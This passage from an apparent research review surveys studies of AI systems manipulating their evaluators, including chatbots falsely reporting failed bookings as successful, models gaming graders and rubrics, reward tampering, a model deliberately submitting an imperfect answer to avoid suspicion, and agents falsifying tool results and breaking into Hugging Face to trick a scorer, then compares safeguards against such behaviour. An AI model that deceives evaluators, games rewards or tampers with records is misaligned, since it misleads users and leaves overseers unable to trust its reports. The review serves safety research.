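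In another task, the chatbot tried to book something with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted the problem. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, or to talk the user out of booking. The false claim is similar to the café assistant's invented bank check, except that it earns a good rating at once. The researchers did not study whether the resulting trust affected later ratings.

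Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when few users are susceptible. In therapy-like conversations, they made most users reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when that minority was only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and not in the rest, using notes about each user's character. It praised a user called Mateo for his courage in admitting that his anger was hurting others when the notes described him as independent, but told him that his staff and family were weak and to blame when the notes described him as gullible.

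In further tests, half the users were susceptible and the chatbot had fewer clues about which ones. It could still learn to tell them from the other users by subtle differences in their first messages or, when those contained no clues, by what they wrote next, though this was a little harder in some settings. A policy can therefore learn its own estimate of an evaluator's state, even if nobody gives it one and the reward model contains none.

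The researchers tried two remedies, and both worked only partly. One was to mix ordinary safety-training data into every round, up to 75 per cent of the total in some runs. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to notice. Those tests were a poor guide anyway: when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original.

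The other remedy was a veto, in which a second language model looked for harmful conversations and the researchers removed them from the positive examples. This often reduced harm, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped claiming successful bookings and instead learned to deceive users by discouraging them from booking. One user was considering a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot didn't mention it, agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. A veto model can recognise a false claim more easily than a suggestion that might be sincere.

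Real people may be harder to influence than these simulated users. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to judge answers to reading questions and 10 computing students to judge solutions to programming problems. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct, and the programmers had ten minutes to judge a piece of code. Small language models produced the answers and code, and participants didn't know whether each came from before or after RLHF.

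| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

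After training, approval rose while the share of correct outputs barely changed. People approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The reading model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests without being correct.

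The programming experiment is more relevant here because its reward was a crude model of the evaluators. In a pilot study, people had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward predicted people's approval better than the full set of tests did, and the policy trained on it exploited the gaps in people's checking. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

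But their evaluators judged each output separately, and the reward ignored anything they might carry over from one judgement to the next. The experiment shows that training on approval can mislead real people, but it isn't evidence about early shaping. The reading model was based on Llama 2, which is now long outdated, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems.

### Measuring what a listener comes to believe

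Later researchers have brought the listener's beliefs into training. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied simulated conversations, such as one in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows five facts about the house, and the buyer assumes that the seller is probably telling the truth. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs about these facts during the conversation. The researchers take the change in the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth from start to end, divide it by the number of messages the seller sends, and call the result belief misalignment.

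Belief misalignment catches a misleading impression even if each sentence is true. It also doesn't count moving the buyer towards the truth against the seller, so it resembles the standard for separating informing from manipulating. When twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were, belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79. A measure of how far beliefs moved in any direction reached 0.74, and counts of false or deceptive statements did worse.

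The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B as the seller. They rewarded some versions for succeeding at the task, some for low belief misalignment, and one for both. The table shows some of the results. KTO and PPO are training algorithms. Higher belief misalignment means more deception.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
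| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, low misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, low misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |

PPO training reduced belief misalignment by 78 per cent compared with the standard model. A model of a listener's beliefs can therefore make a policy more honest if the reward compares those beliefs with the facts. This requires a list of the facts, which is easy to compile for five features of an invented house and much harder for a cash-flow forecast.

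Abdulhai and colleagues say the improvement came without a significant loss in task performance, but the task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the version trained only to succeed at the task also ended at 0.40. Something in the training itself may have gone wrong. Since the task-only version didn't get better at selling, the experiment can't show whether a seller that learns to sell better also learns to deceive more. The seller that imitated filtered conversations halved its belief misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

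Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, had opposite effects in two comparisons. On the house task, it raised a 70-billion-parameter model's belief misalignment from 0.20 to 0.67. When a smaller model gave nutrition advice, it lowered the figure from 0.44 to 0.13. The researchers suggest that such training makes models more honest where accuracy helps with the task and more deceptive where deception helps. They did not examine whether deceptive sellers did most of their misleading early in the conversation, and the measure would not show this because it compares only the start and the end.

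In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed a simulated evaluator over a longer period. A language model acted as a consultant and completed 14 connected tasks for a start-up, while another model supervised it. After every attempt, the supervisor updated separate scores for trust, satisfaction with the work and comfort in the relationship, which all started at 0 and could range from −1 to 1. Random events put the consultant under pressure, for example by revealing data that contradicted its earlier estimates. A third model read the whole record afterwards and looked for deception.

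The researchers ran this with 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Deception became more common under pressure, and some models that had seemed honest in short tests deceived the supervisor in this longer one. It often began with one misleading statement, and later ones built on it. Deception was associated with falls in the supervisor's trust and comfort, even when the work still looked good.

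This is some evidence that deceiving an evaluator who remembers can be a poor way to earn trust. It fits the version of the four-message example in which the café owner soon learns that nobody checked the bank statements. But Xu and colleagues did not train the consultants, so they could not tell whether a consultant that lost trust after a lie would learn to be honest or to lie more carefully. Difficult tasks may also have caused both the lies and the loss of trust. The simulated supervisor kept recent exchanges word for word and had summaries of the rest, so it could probably notice contradictions more easily than a busy person could.

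### Learning to convince a model grader

A policy can exploit a language-model evaluator even if the evaluator has no lasting impressions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a grader reads a solution to a school maths problem and answers the question "Is the answer correct?" The policy's reward rises with the probability the grader assigns to "Yes", so it depends on how confident the grader is in the answer.

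This worked very well at first. A small model's accuracy soon rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, nearly matching a version that learned from the true answers. But with much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer again and again. The policy had at first raised the grader's confidence by solving the problems, but later did so by sounding certain. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes.

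Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Showing the grader the correct answers to some of the problems helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when the grader had answers to 10 per cent of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1 per cent. The grader judged one solution at a time, so there was no early impression to shape, but the result supports the distinction between rewarding a belief and rewarding the fact that the belief is about.

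A similar problem occurs in tasks without a single correct answer, where developers often give the grader a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics and had both the training grader and a stronger one assess the answers. The models learned to satisfy the training grader without writing better answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites other research in which models met the wording of a rubric while their answers got worse overall.

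*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the grader's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a term for the grader's biases, and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term instead of the quality. The biases include a preference for long answers, sycophancy, and "self-certification", which presumably means giving credit for an answer's claims about its own quality, as with the invented bank check.

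In this formula, the bias depends only on the answer being graded. A grader that has read earlier answers could be biased by those too, and a policy could then use them to increase the bias before a later answer is graded. The studies of model judges discussed earlier suggest that earlier answers do affect later grades, but the policies in these training experiments had no opportunity to exploit this.

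### From convincing the grader to interfering with it

A policy can also tamper with its reward by changing the tests, logs or other channels through which the grader sees the work. Wang and colleagues expect this risk to grow as models gain access to more tools.

The best-known early experiment is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues. They trained models on a constructed series of tasks that began with flattery and moved on to more serious cheating, then tested whether the models would go on to tamper with their own reward. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that the models did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and tried to hide it in seven of those. No person's impressions influenced the reward, and nobody modelled an evaluator's state. Only the seven attempts at concealment resemble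 belief tampering, because hiding the change makes sense only if someone might look.

Ozer and colleagues also describe later, more concerning research in which models learned to exploit the rewards for coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. In one test, such a model was asked to help with safety research and attempted sabotage 12 per cent of the time.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 that the company had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. For each version, they trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences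 swapped.

Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. With a version from early in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40 per cent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24 per cent of the time. With a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, although OpenAI had not set out to teach the model to care about graders.

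The pattern also held for harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other parties changed much less. In another experiment, teaching a different model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

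These models learned to take account of a grader that nobody had described in their reward, so a memoryless reward model can't guarantee a policy that ignores its evaluator. But the experiment changed the models' beliefs about what the grader wanted and did not involve the grader's own beliefs. No one has tested whether such a policy would also track a particular evaluator's growing trust and try to increase it early.

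Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's documentation that involves an evaluator's beliefs. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because it reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A rule that simply rewards high scores would not lead one to expect a model to give up some of its score to avoid suspicion. The person the model had in mind was hypothetical, and a single case doesn't show how often models do this.

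The largest documented case was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat and about 700 of those joined the attack. The reason the agents gave most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

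Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat. But from reading about the test, they wrongly expected the scorer to fail anyone who had obviously cheated, so they spent days making their cheating look legitimate. A policy can thus put great effort into influencing an evaluator while being wrong about how it judges, much as Guo and colleagues' robot did when it misjudged how people would respond to bad advice.

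The evaluator here was a program, so the agents could not win its trust, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators did not find agents shaping a person's impressions early on. Their inquiry covered one week and mostly concerned one unreleased model, but the problem extends beyond that model and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

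The agents tampered with their records, which is more worrying for belief correction because the method depends on a record that the policy can't change. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified. The examples Greenblatt describes were easy-to-spot trials of the technique. Agents also tried to rewrite past logs, but the investigators saw no successful change to the authoritative record. An assistant that could change that record would no longer need to convince the café owner that it had opened the bank statements, because it could add a false entry to the log.

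## Safeguards in the training objective

Belief correction changes the training objective so that an agent no longer benefits from misleading the evaluator. Other methods change which ratings count towards the reward for an action, or hold the evaluator's state fixed when computing that reward. Researchers designed several of these methods to stop agents from tampering with a reward function, and not all of them protect an evaluator's beliefs.

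### Tracing the paths to the reward

A causal influence diagram helps to check whether a training method gives an agent an incentive to manipulate its overseer. In these diagrams, a square stands for one of the agent's decisions, a diamond for its reward and a circle for any other relevant variable. A solid arrow means that one variable can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental goal as something the agent can bring about that in turn raises its reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward.

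In the café example, message four affects the reward through two paths. It leads the owner to believe, mistakenly, that the assistant checked the bank statements, which affects the owner's rating of message five and therefore the reward. It also affects the quality of the forecast, which in turn affects the rating and the reward. Developers want to cut the path through mistaken beliefs and keep the one through the quality of the work. This is difficult because owners must form a belief about the work before they can reward its quality, so the second path also passes through their beliefs.

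When a policy trains against a reward model, the diagram should show that model's calculations instead of the owner's beliefs. If the reward model tracks the owner's beliefs, message four changes its estimate of them, which changes the predicted rating of message five. A memoryless reward model has no such path between messages.

Everitt and colleagues add that if a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to learn more from it. If the owner's answer to a question about opening hours does nothing except help the assistant write the forecast, the assistant gains nothing by distorting the answer.

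Giving the evaluator better tools doesn't remove the path through their beliefs. The essay *reward hacking from a causal perspective* considers scalable oversight, in which AI systems help a person evaluate an agent's work, and interpretability, which examines the agent's internal workings. In both cases, the diagram still shows that the agent has an incentive to deceive or manipulate the person. With interpretability, the agent may also have an incentive to obscure its reasoning.

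### Designs that protect the reward function

Everitt and colleagues analyse several designs in a version of their grid world where the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also avoid the user or change the settings itself.

In current-reward optimisation, the agent scores every future outcome with the reward function it has now. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the situation at time t and Θₜ is the reward function's settings at that time, so it can gain by changing the settings. A current-reward agent deciding at time k instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so later changes to the settings don't alter how it scores an outcome.

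If the agent plans for changes in its own goals, it predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds, which is bad by its present standard, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its present goals will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds after the correction.

This analysis treats what the user wants as fixed. Suppose instead that the assistant can change the café owner's beliefs, and that those beliefs determine whether the owner asks for a correction. If the current reward function overvalues optimistic forecasts, an assistant that plans for changes to its reward function benefits from keeping the owner unaware that past forecasts were too high. Its message affects the owner's beliefs, which affect the next reward function, and therefore the assistant's later actions and the outcomes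 that the current reward function scores. An assistant that ignores future changes to its reward function has no such incentive, but it can behave inconsistently. For example, an agent might move rocks into the goal area and, after its reward function changes, have to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) similarly argues that an agent certain of its goal has a reason to manage the people who could overrule it, even if that goal is human welfare and is correctly specified. The agent can make those people less likely to intervene without harming the population at large. Under certain conditions, an agent that is unsure of its goal prefers to defer to the people who could overrule it.

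Current-reward optimisation protects the reward function but not its inputs. If the function gives higher scores when it estimates that the owner is more trusting, raising the owner's trust still raises the reward.

Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with inputs as a separate problem. In their example, an agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function gives it the same reward as for real diamonds. One remedy is a reward function that takes the agent's entire history as input, and so can distinguish pictures the agent added from real diamonds. Such a function exists in principle whenever some fixed course of action reliably does the task, but writing it may be as hard as solving the task.

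Another remedy bases the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. The agent has to keep track of the real diamonds to plan, so the pictures don't fool it. In the café example, developers would reward the assistant when its internal model represents the bank statements as checked, whatever the owner believes. This stops the assistant from earning reward by changing the owner's beliefs, but only if developers can read the assistant's beliefs correctly, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If they misread some internal states, the policy can learn to enter them.

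Direct learning uses no separate reward function. The agent treats what the user wants as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Falsifying the feedback would only make it harder for the agent to discover that fact, which determines its reward. In the grid world, such an agent goes straight to the user to find out what to collect and ignores any source it knows is unreliable. Belief correction also relies on this approach.

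The protection disappears if the agent can change the fact it is supposed to discover. If the target is whatever the café owner currently wants, the assistant can gain by persuading the owner to want a forecast that is easier to produce. The target therefore has to be something the conversation can't alter.

Direct learning also needs an assumption about how feedback relates to what people want. The agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the true reward. Developers often assume that people act roughly rationally, but people the agent has misled may not. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction or seek evidence by unwelcome means, such as interrogating the user.

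A counterfactual reward scores the agent with the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid world, that policy is to walk to the user and stay there, so the agent predicts the correction and pursues diamonds. For the café, a developer could predict the standards the owner would have applied after a session with a plain, scripted assistant, and judge the real assistant by them. The real assistant's messages then can't change the standards, but a false account of its work can still make the work appear to meet them.

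This method needs a good model of how the owner's beliefs would have developed in the scripted session. It can also discard what the owner learned in the real session. If an explanation of the tax bill leads the owner to ask for more monthly detail, a reward based on the scripted session may not reflect that request.

### Holding the evaluator's state at a baseline

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises several of these designs. It divides the world into a robust part, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate part, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent maximises only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

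In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. An assistant trained like this might exploit trust that its owner already had.

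A state-tracking reward model can apply the same idea by computing each score with a baseline impression instead of the one the assistant has created. In the four-message example, message two of the shaping conversation has an apparent quality of 0.6, and the invented bank check has raised the owner's impression to 1.0, so its predicted rating is (0.6 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.80. If the model instead uses 0.7, the impression the honest policy would have left, the score is (0.6 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.65. Scoring every message this way gives both policies a total of 2.70, so the shaping policy no longer scores higher than the honest one.

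This safeguard is easier to apply when the reward model tracks the evaluator's state explicitly, because a model that tracks it implicitly has no separate variable to replace.

The baseline must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three choices: how the state would develop under a trusted policy, a rule for how it normally develops, or the state's current value. They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't measure the effects involved. For example, nobody can observe a conversation in which the assistant makes a false claim but the owner's trust develops as if it hadn't.

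The tie at 2.70 also shows a limitation, because the message with the false claim still scores 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the honest one. To remove that gain, the developer would have to protect the owner's belief about the bank check too, and compute the rating as if the owner believed that no check had taken place. An assistant that really opened the statements would then get no credit for reporting it. If the developer protected every belief about the assistant's work, the reward would hardly depend on the work.

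Beliefs also affect one another. A single message can change the owner's trust in the assistant, their understanding of the forecast and their view of last year's accounts. In most evaluation tasks, beliefs are therefore unlikely to divide cleanly into protected and open ones. The method suits a general state such as trust or mood better than beliefs about particular facts.

Removing an incentive to influence a state does not prevent accidental influence on it. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that stays shut when someone fumbles with it but opens easily when pressed in the right places.

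They tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust. The method slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of recommendations. Some drift remained because the simulated readers grew to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Evaluators' beliefs may be unstable in the same way. If confident wording misleads people, a policy that writes confidently for other reasons will mislead them too.

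### Training a fresh agent after each round

Developers can also avoid rewarding a policy in later rounds of training for changing its owners' beliefs. They use the owners' ratings of one policy's conversations to train a new reward model, then use that model to train a new policy from the original starting point. The old policy's messages may have changed the owners' beliefs, but the resulting ratings affect only the new policy's reward. Anthropic trained an early assistant this way, though for other reasons.

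This removes a policy's incentive to use one round to prepare evaluators for the next, but not its incentives within a round. If owners praise invented bank checks, the next reward model will give such claims high scores, and the new policy can learn to make them without interacting with those owners. If the reward model tracks trust, an early message can still raise the scores of later ones in the same conversation.

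Unless the developers also replace the evaluators, the new policy will be judged by people whose beliefs the old one has changed. Krueger and colleagues tried a related remedy, moving recommenders to a different group of users at every step. The recommenders regularly returned to the same groups, so this weakened the incentive to change users without removing it. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment, the swapping at first slowed both learning and the drift in users' interests, but later led to more accurate recommendations and more drift.

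Fresh agents also delay feedback, because developers have to collect a full batch of conversations before they can use any ratings. This rules out methods in which a person corrects an agent while it works. Choosing training recipes by their ratings over several rounds could restore the incentive, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' game.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

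A more drastic change is to reward each message only for what it earns at once. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with approval from an overseer who looks ahead. An ordinary agent maximises its reward for the current step plus the expected sum of later rewards. A MONA agent maximises only

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but mainly ones whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

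Later ratings no longer count towards the objective for the current action, so training no longer rewards the agent for raising them. In the four-message example, an extra 0.1 of apparent quality in message one adds 0.05 to the objective instead of 0.172. In Oberman's model, resetting a person's reliance often enough has a similar effect.

A message containing the invented bank check still gets a higher score. The assistant can also raise its score by convincing the overseer that a poor message will be useful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and recommend combining MONA with methods that address single-step reward hacking. Belief correction could be one of these methods.

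Experiments in three settings compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the setting closest to impression shaping, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their difficulty. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which bad code could easily pass. The MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

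In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the researchers changed an applicant from Welsh to English. The monitor hardly ever objected. The MONA-trained model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

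The last setting was a grid world in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera to score with both boxes, while the short-sighted agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the approval signal noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

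These results show that short-sighted training can prevent an early step from corrupting the evaluation of a later one. But the language-model tasks had only two steps each, and none of the settings included an evaluator whose trust grew over time. Developers would also have to check that their algorithm is short-sighted in practice, since some of Krueger and colleagues' agents still cooperated when the discount factor was zero.

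The protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result when a frozen model completed the decision. The agent again learned to encode nationality, this time in a way that influenced the frozen model. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines the open question of how much approval can depend on outcomes before MONA reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

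A state-tracking reward model could therefore be a poor source of approval. Suppose it supplied rᴬ by forecasting the owner's ratings of the next three messages, each with a quality of 0.7. The invented bank check would receive about 0.37 more approval than the honest first message, because it would raise all three ratings. This would restore the incentive to shape impressions. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar concern about prediction markets, where traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and increase the approval. The overseer should judge whether a message helps with the forecast, not whether it will lead to good ratings.

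One way to reduce mistaken ratings conflicts with keeping outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show evaluators the simulated results of an AI's advice before they rate it. This may expose sycophantic advice, but it can also reward multi-step plans that the evaluator doesn't understand. Showing evaluators a log of the files the assistant opened before sending a message avoids much of this conflict, because the log records work already done.

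Using MONA also means losing good plans that an overseer would not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a blunder. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

### Penalising predicted shifts

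A developer can also leave the agent able to achieve its objective by influencing a person's thinking, but penalise it for doing so. This penalty requires a model that predicts how an interaction will change the person, so the belief model becomes part of the safeguard.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users. They trained a network on 7,500 sequences of ten interactions to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how a new recommender would change those preferences. They defined two "safe" baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations.

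The penalised recommender maximised the sum of three values, which measured how well its recommendations suited the user's current preferences and each of the two baselines. The table shows average totals over an interaction for recommenders that the researchers trained and evaluated using the simulated users' true behaviour.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
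|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement (first column) by about 30 per cent. The penalised training maximised the sum, so the higher sum is not independent evidence of a benefit.

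The penalty also worked when the recommender trained against the learned user model. Judged by the users' true preferences, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the one that manipulated users was more than double the true sum, and this is the case where a safeguard most needs to be accurate.

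The researchers also acknowledge that real preferences may change in more complex ways than the simulated ones. As with belief correction, the data needed for evaluators may be hard to collect without exposing people to manipulation.

A safe baseline is also hard to choose. Random recommendations are a tolerable substitute for having no recommender, but an assistant that sent random messages would destroy the café owner's trust. Compared with that baseline, any competent assistant would appear to cause a large, suspicious shift.

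Suppose the developer instead uses the honest policy from the four-message example as the baseline. Before each of the last three messages, the reward model measures how far the owner's impression exceeds the baseline of 0.7 and subtracts λ times this excess. Before the penalty, the shaping policy scores 0.34 higher than the honest policy. Its excess adds up to 0.68, so it scores lower than the honest policy if λ is above 0.5.

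But another assistant may send a first message with a true quality of 0.9, followed by three messages of 0.7. It does better work than the honest baseline policy and deserves the extra trust, yet it scores lower than that policy if λ is above about 0.7. Only a narrow range of penalties discourages the false claim without also discouraging the better opening, and a developer would not know that range in advance.

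A developer can avoid this problem by using accurate beliefs as the baseline, much as Abdulhai and colleagues did with their simulated seller. The penalty then applies only to trust that the assistant has not earned, but the developer has to know the facts to set that baseline.

### When the evaluator's preferences can change

In the 2024 paper with the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. They assume that the developer already knows these preferences and how the system would affect them. The difficulties they find therefore remain even with a perfect model of the person.

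| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores objections from before the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or cause later misery |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
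| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided that the system does not alter how they develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Can still reward clickbait and limits performance |
| Privileged reward | Those that the developer considers correct | Requires a value judgement and can still reward unwanted influence |
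| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have, each of which must favour the result at least as much as inaction | May permit only inaction |

Judging a system by a person's initial preferences stops it from changing the standard, but this fixed reward model can still favour changing the person as a means to an end. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then hates being a poet and rates each step at minus 10, but his original ambition still determines the reward.

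Unambiguous desirability would protect Derek from such a change, but it can be too cautious to be useful. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy acceptable to him both before and after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. Several of the objectives also depend on knowing what would happen if the system did nothing, which can be hard to define.

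Changes in an evaluator's factual beliefs are less of a problem than changes in their preferences. A café owner's beliefs about whether anyone checked the bank statements may change, but the fact does not depend on them. A developer can therefore justify favouring the judgement of an owner who knows the facts. But the assistant may still have an incentive to mislead the real owner. If the reward covers only the forecast's accuracy, the assistant can gain by making false claims that win enough of the owner's trust to get access to more accounts. The developer would also have to include the owner's objection to being misled in the reward.

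## Safeguards in how evaluation and deployment are run

Without changing the training objective, developers can also change who judges an assistant, when the judge does so and how much of the session the judge remembers. Oberman's model is useful here because it applies the same formulas to three such measures. In the model, a system can give up a little approval now to make a person rely on it more later.

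### A launch check, a cap and a reset

Oberman proves that checking a person's reliance on an assistant at launch does not limit the assistant's later influence. A developer might, for example, approve the product because the café owner follows almost none of its advice on launch day. The protocol he analyses also requires that no message shift the person's behaviour by more than their current reliance allows, but every message meets this condition automatically, since someone who follows 10 per cent of the advice can't be moved by more than 10 per cent. The messages can still raise reliance over time. In his main numerical case, the best policy takes it from zero to about 0.47 in 64 rounds, and all 64 messages pass. Requiring a lower starting level doesn't help, because a sufficiently patient system can push reliance above any level short of complete. A check for changed behaviour can also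 miss a flattering message, because the message may recommend what the owner was going to do anyway.

A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level however the conversation goes. Oberman measures part of a person's loss by what they could still secure through their own choices, whatever the system told them. If each round is worth at most 1 and the cap is C, this part of the loss is at most C / (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. Even a low cap can give a weak guarantee. When γ is 0.95, a person has at most 20 to lose in total, so a cap of 5 per cent, which limits the loss to 20, gives no protection. A cap of 1 per cent limits the loss to 4. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit.

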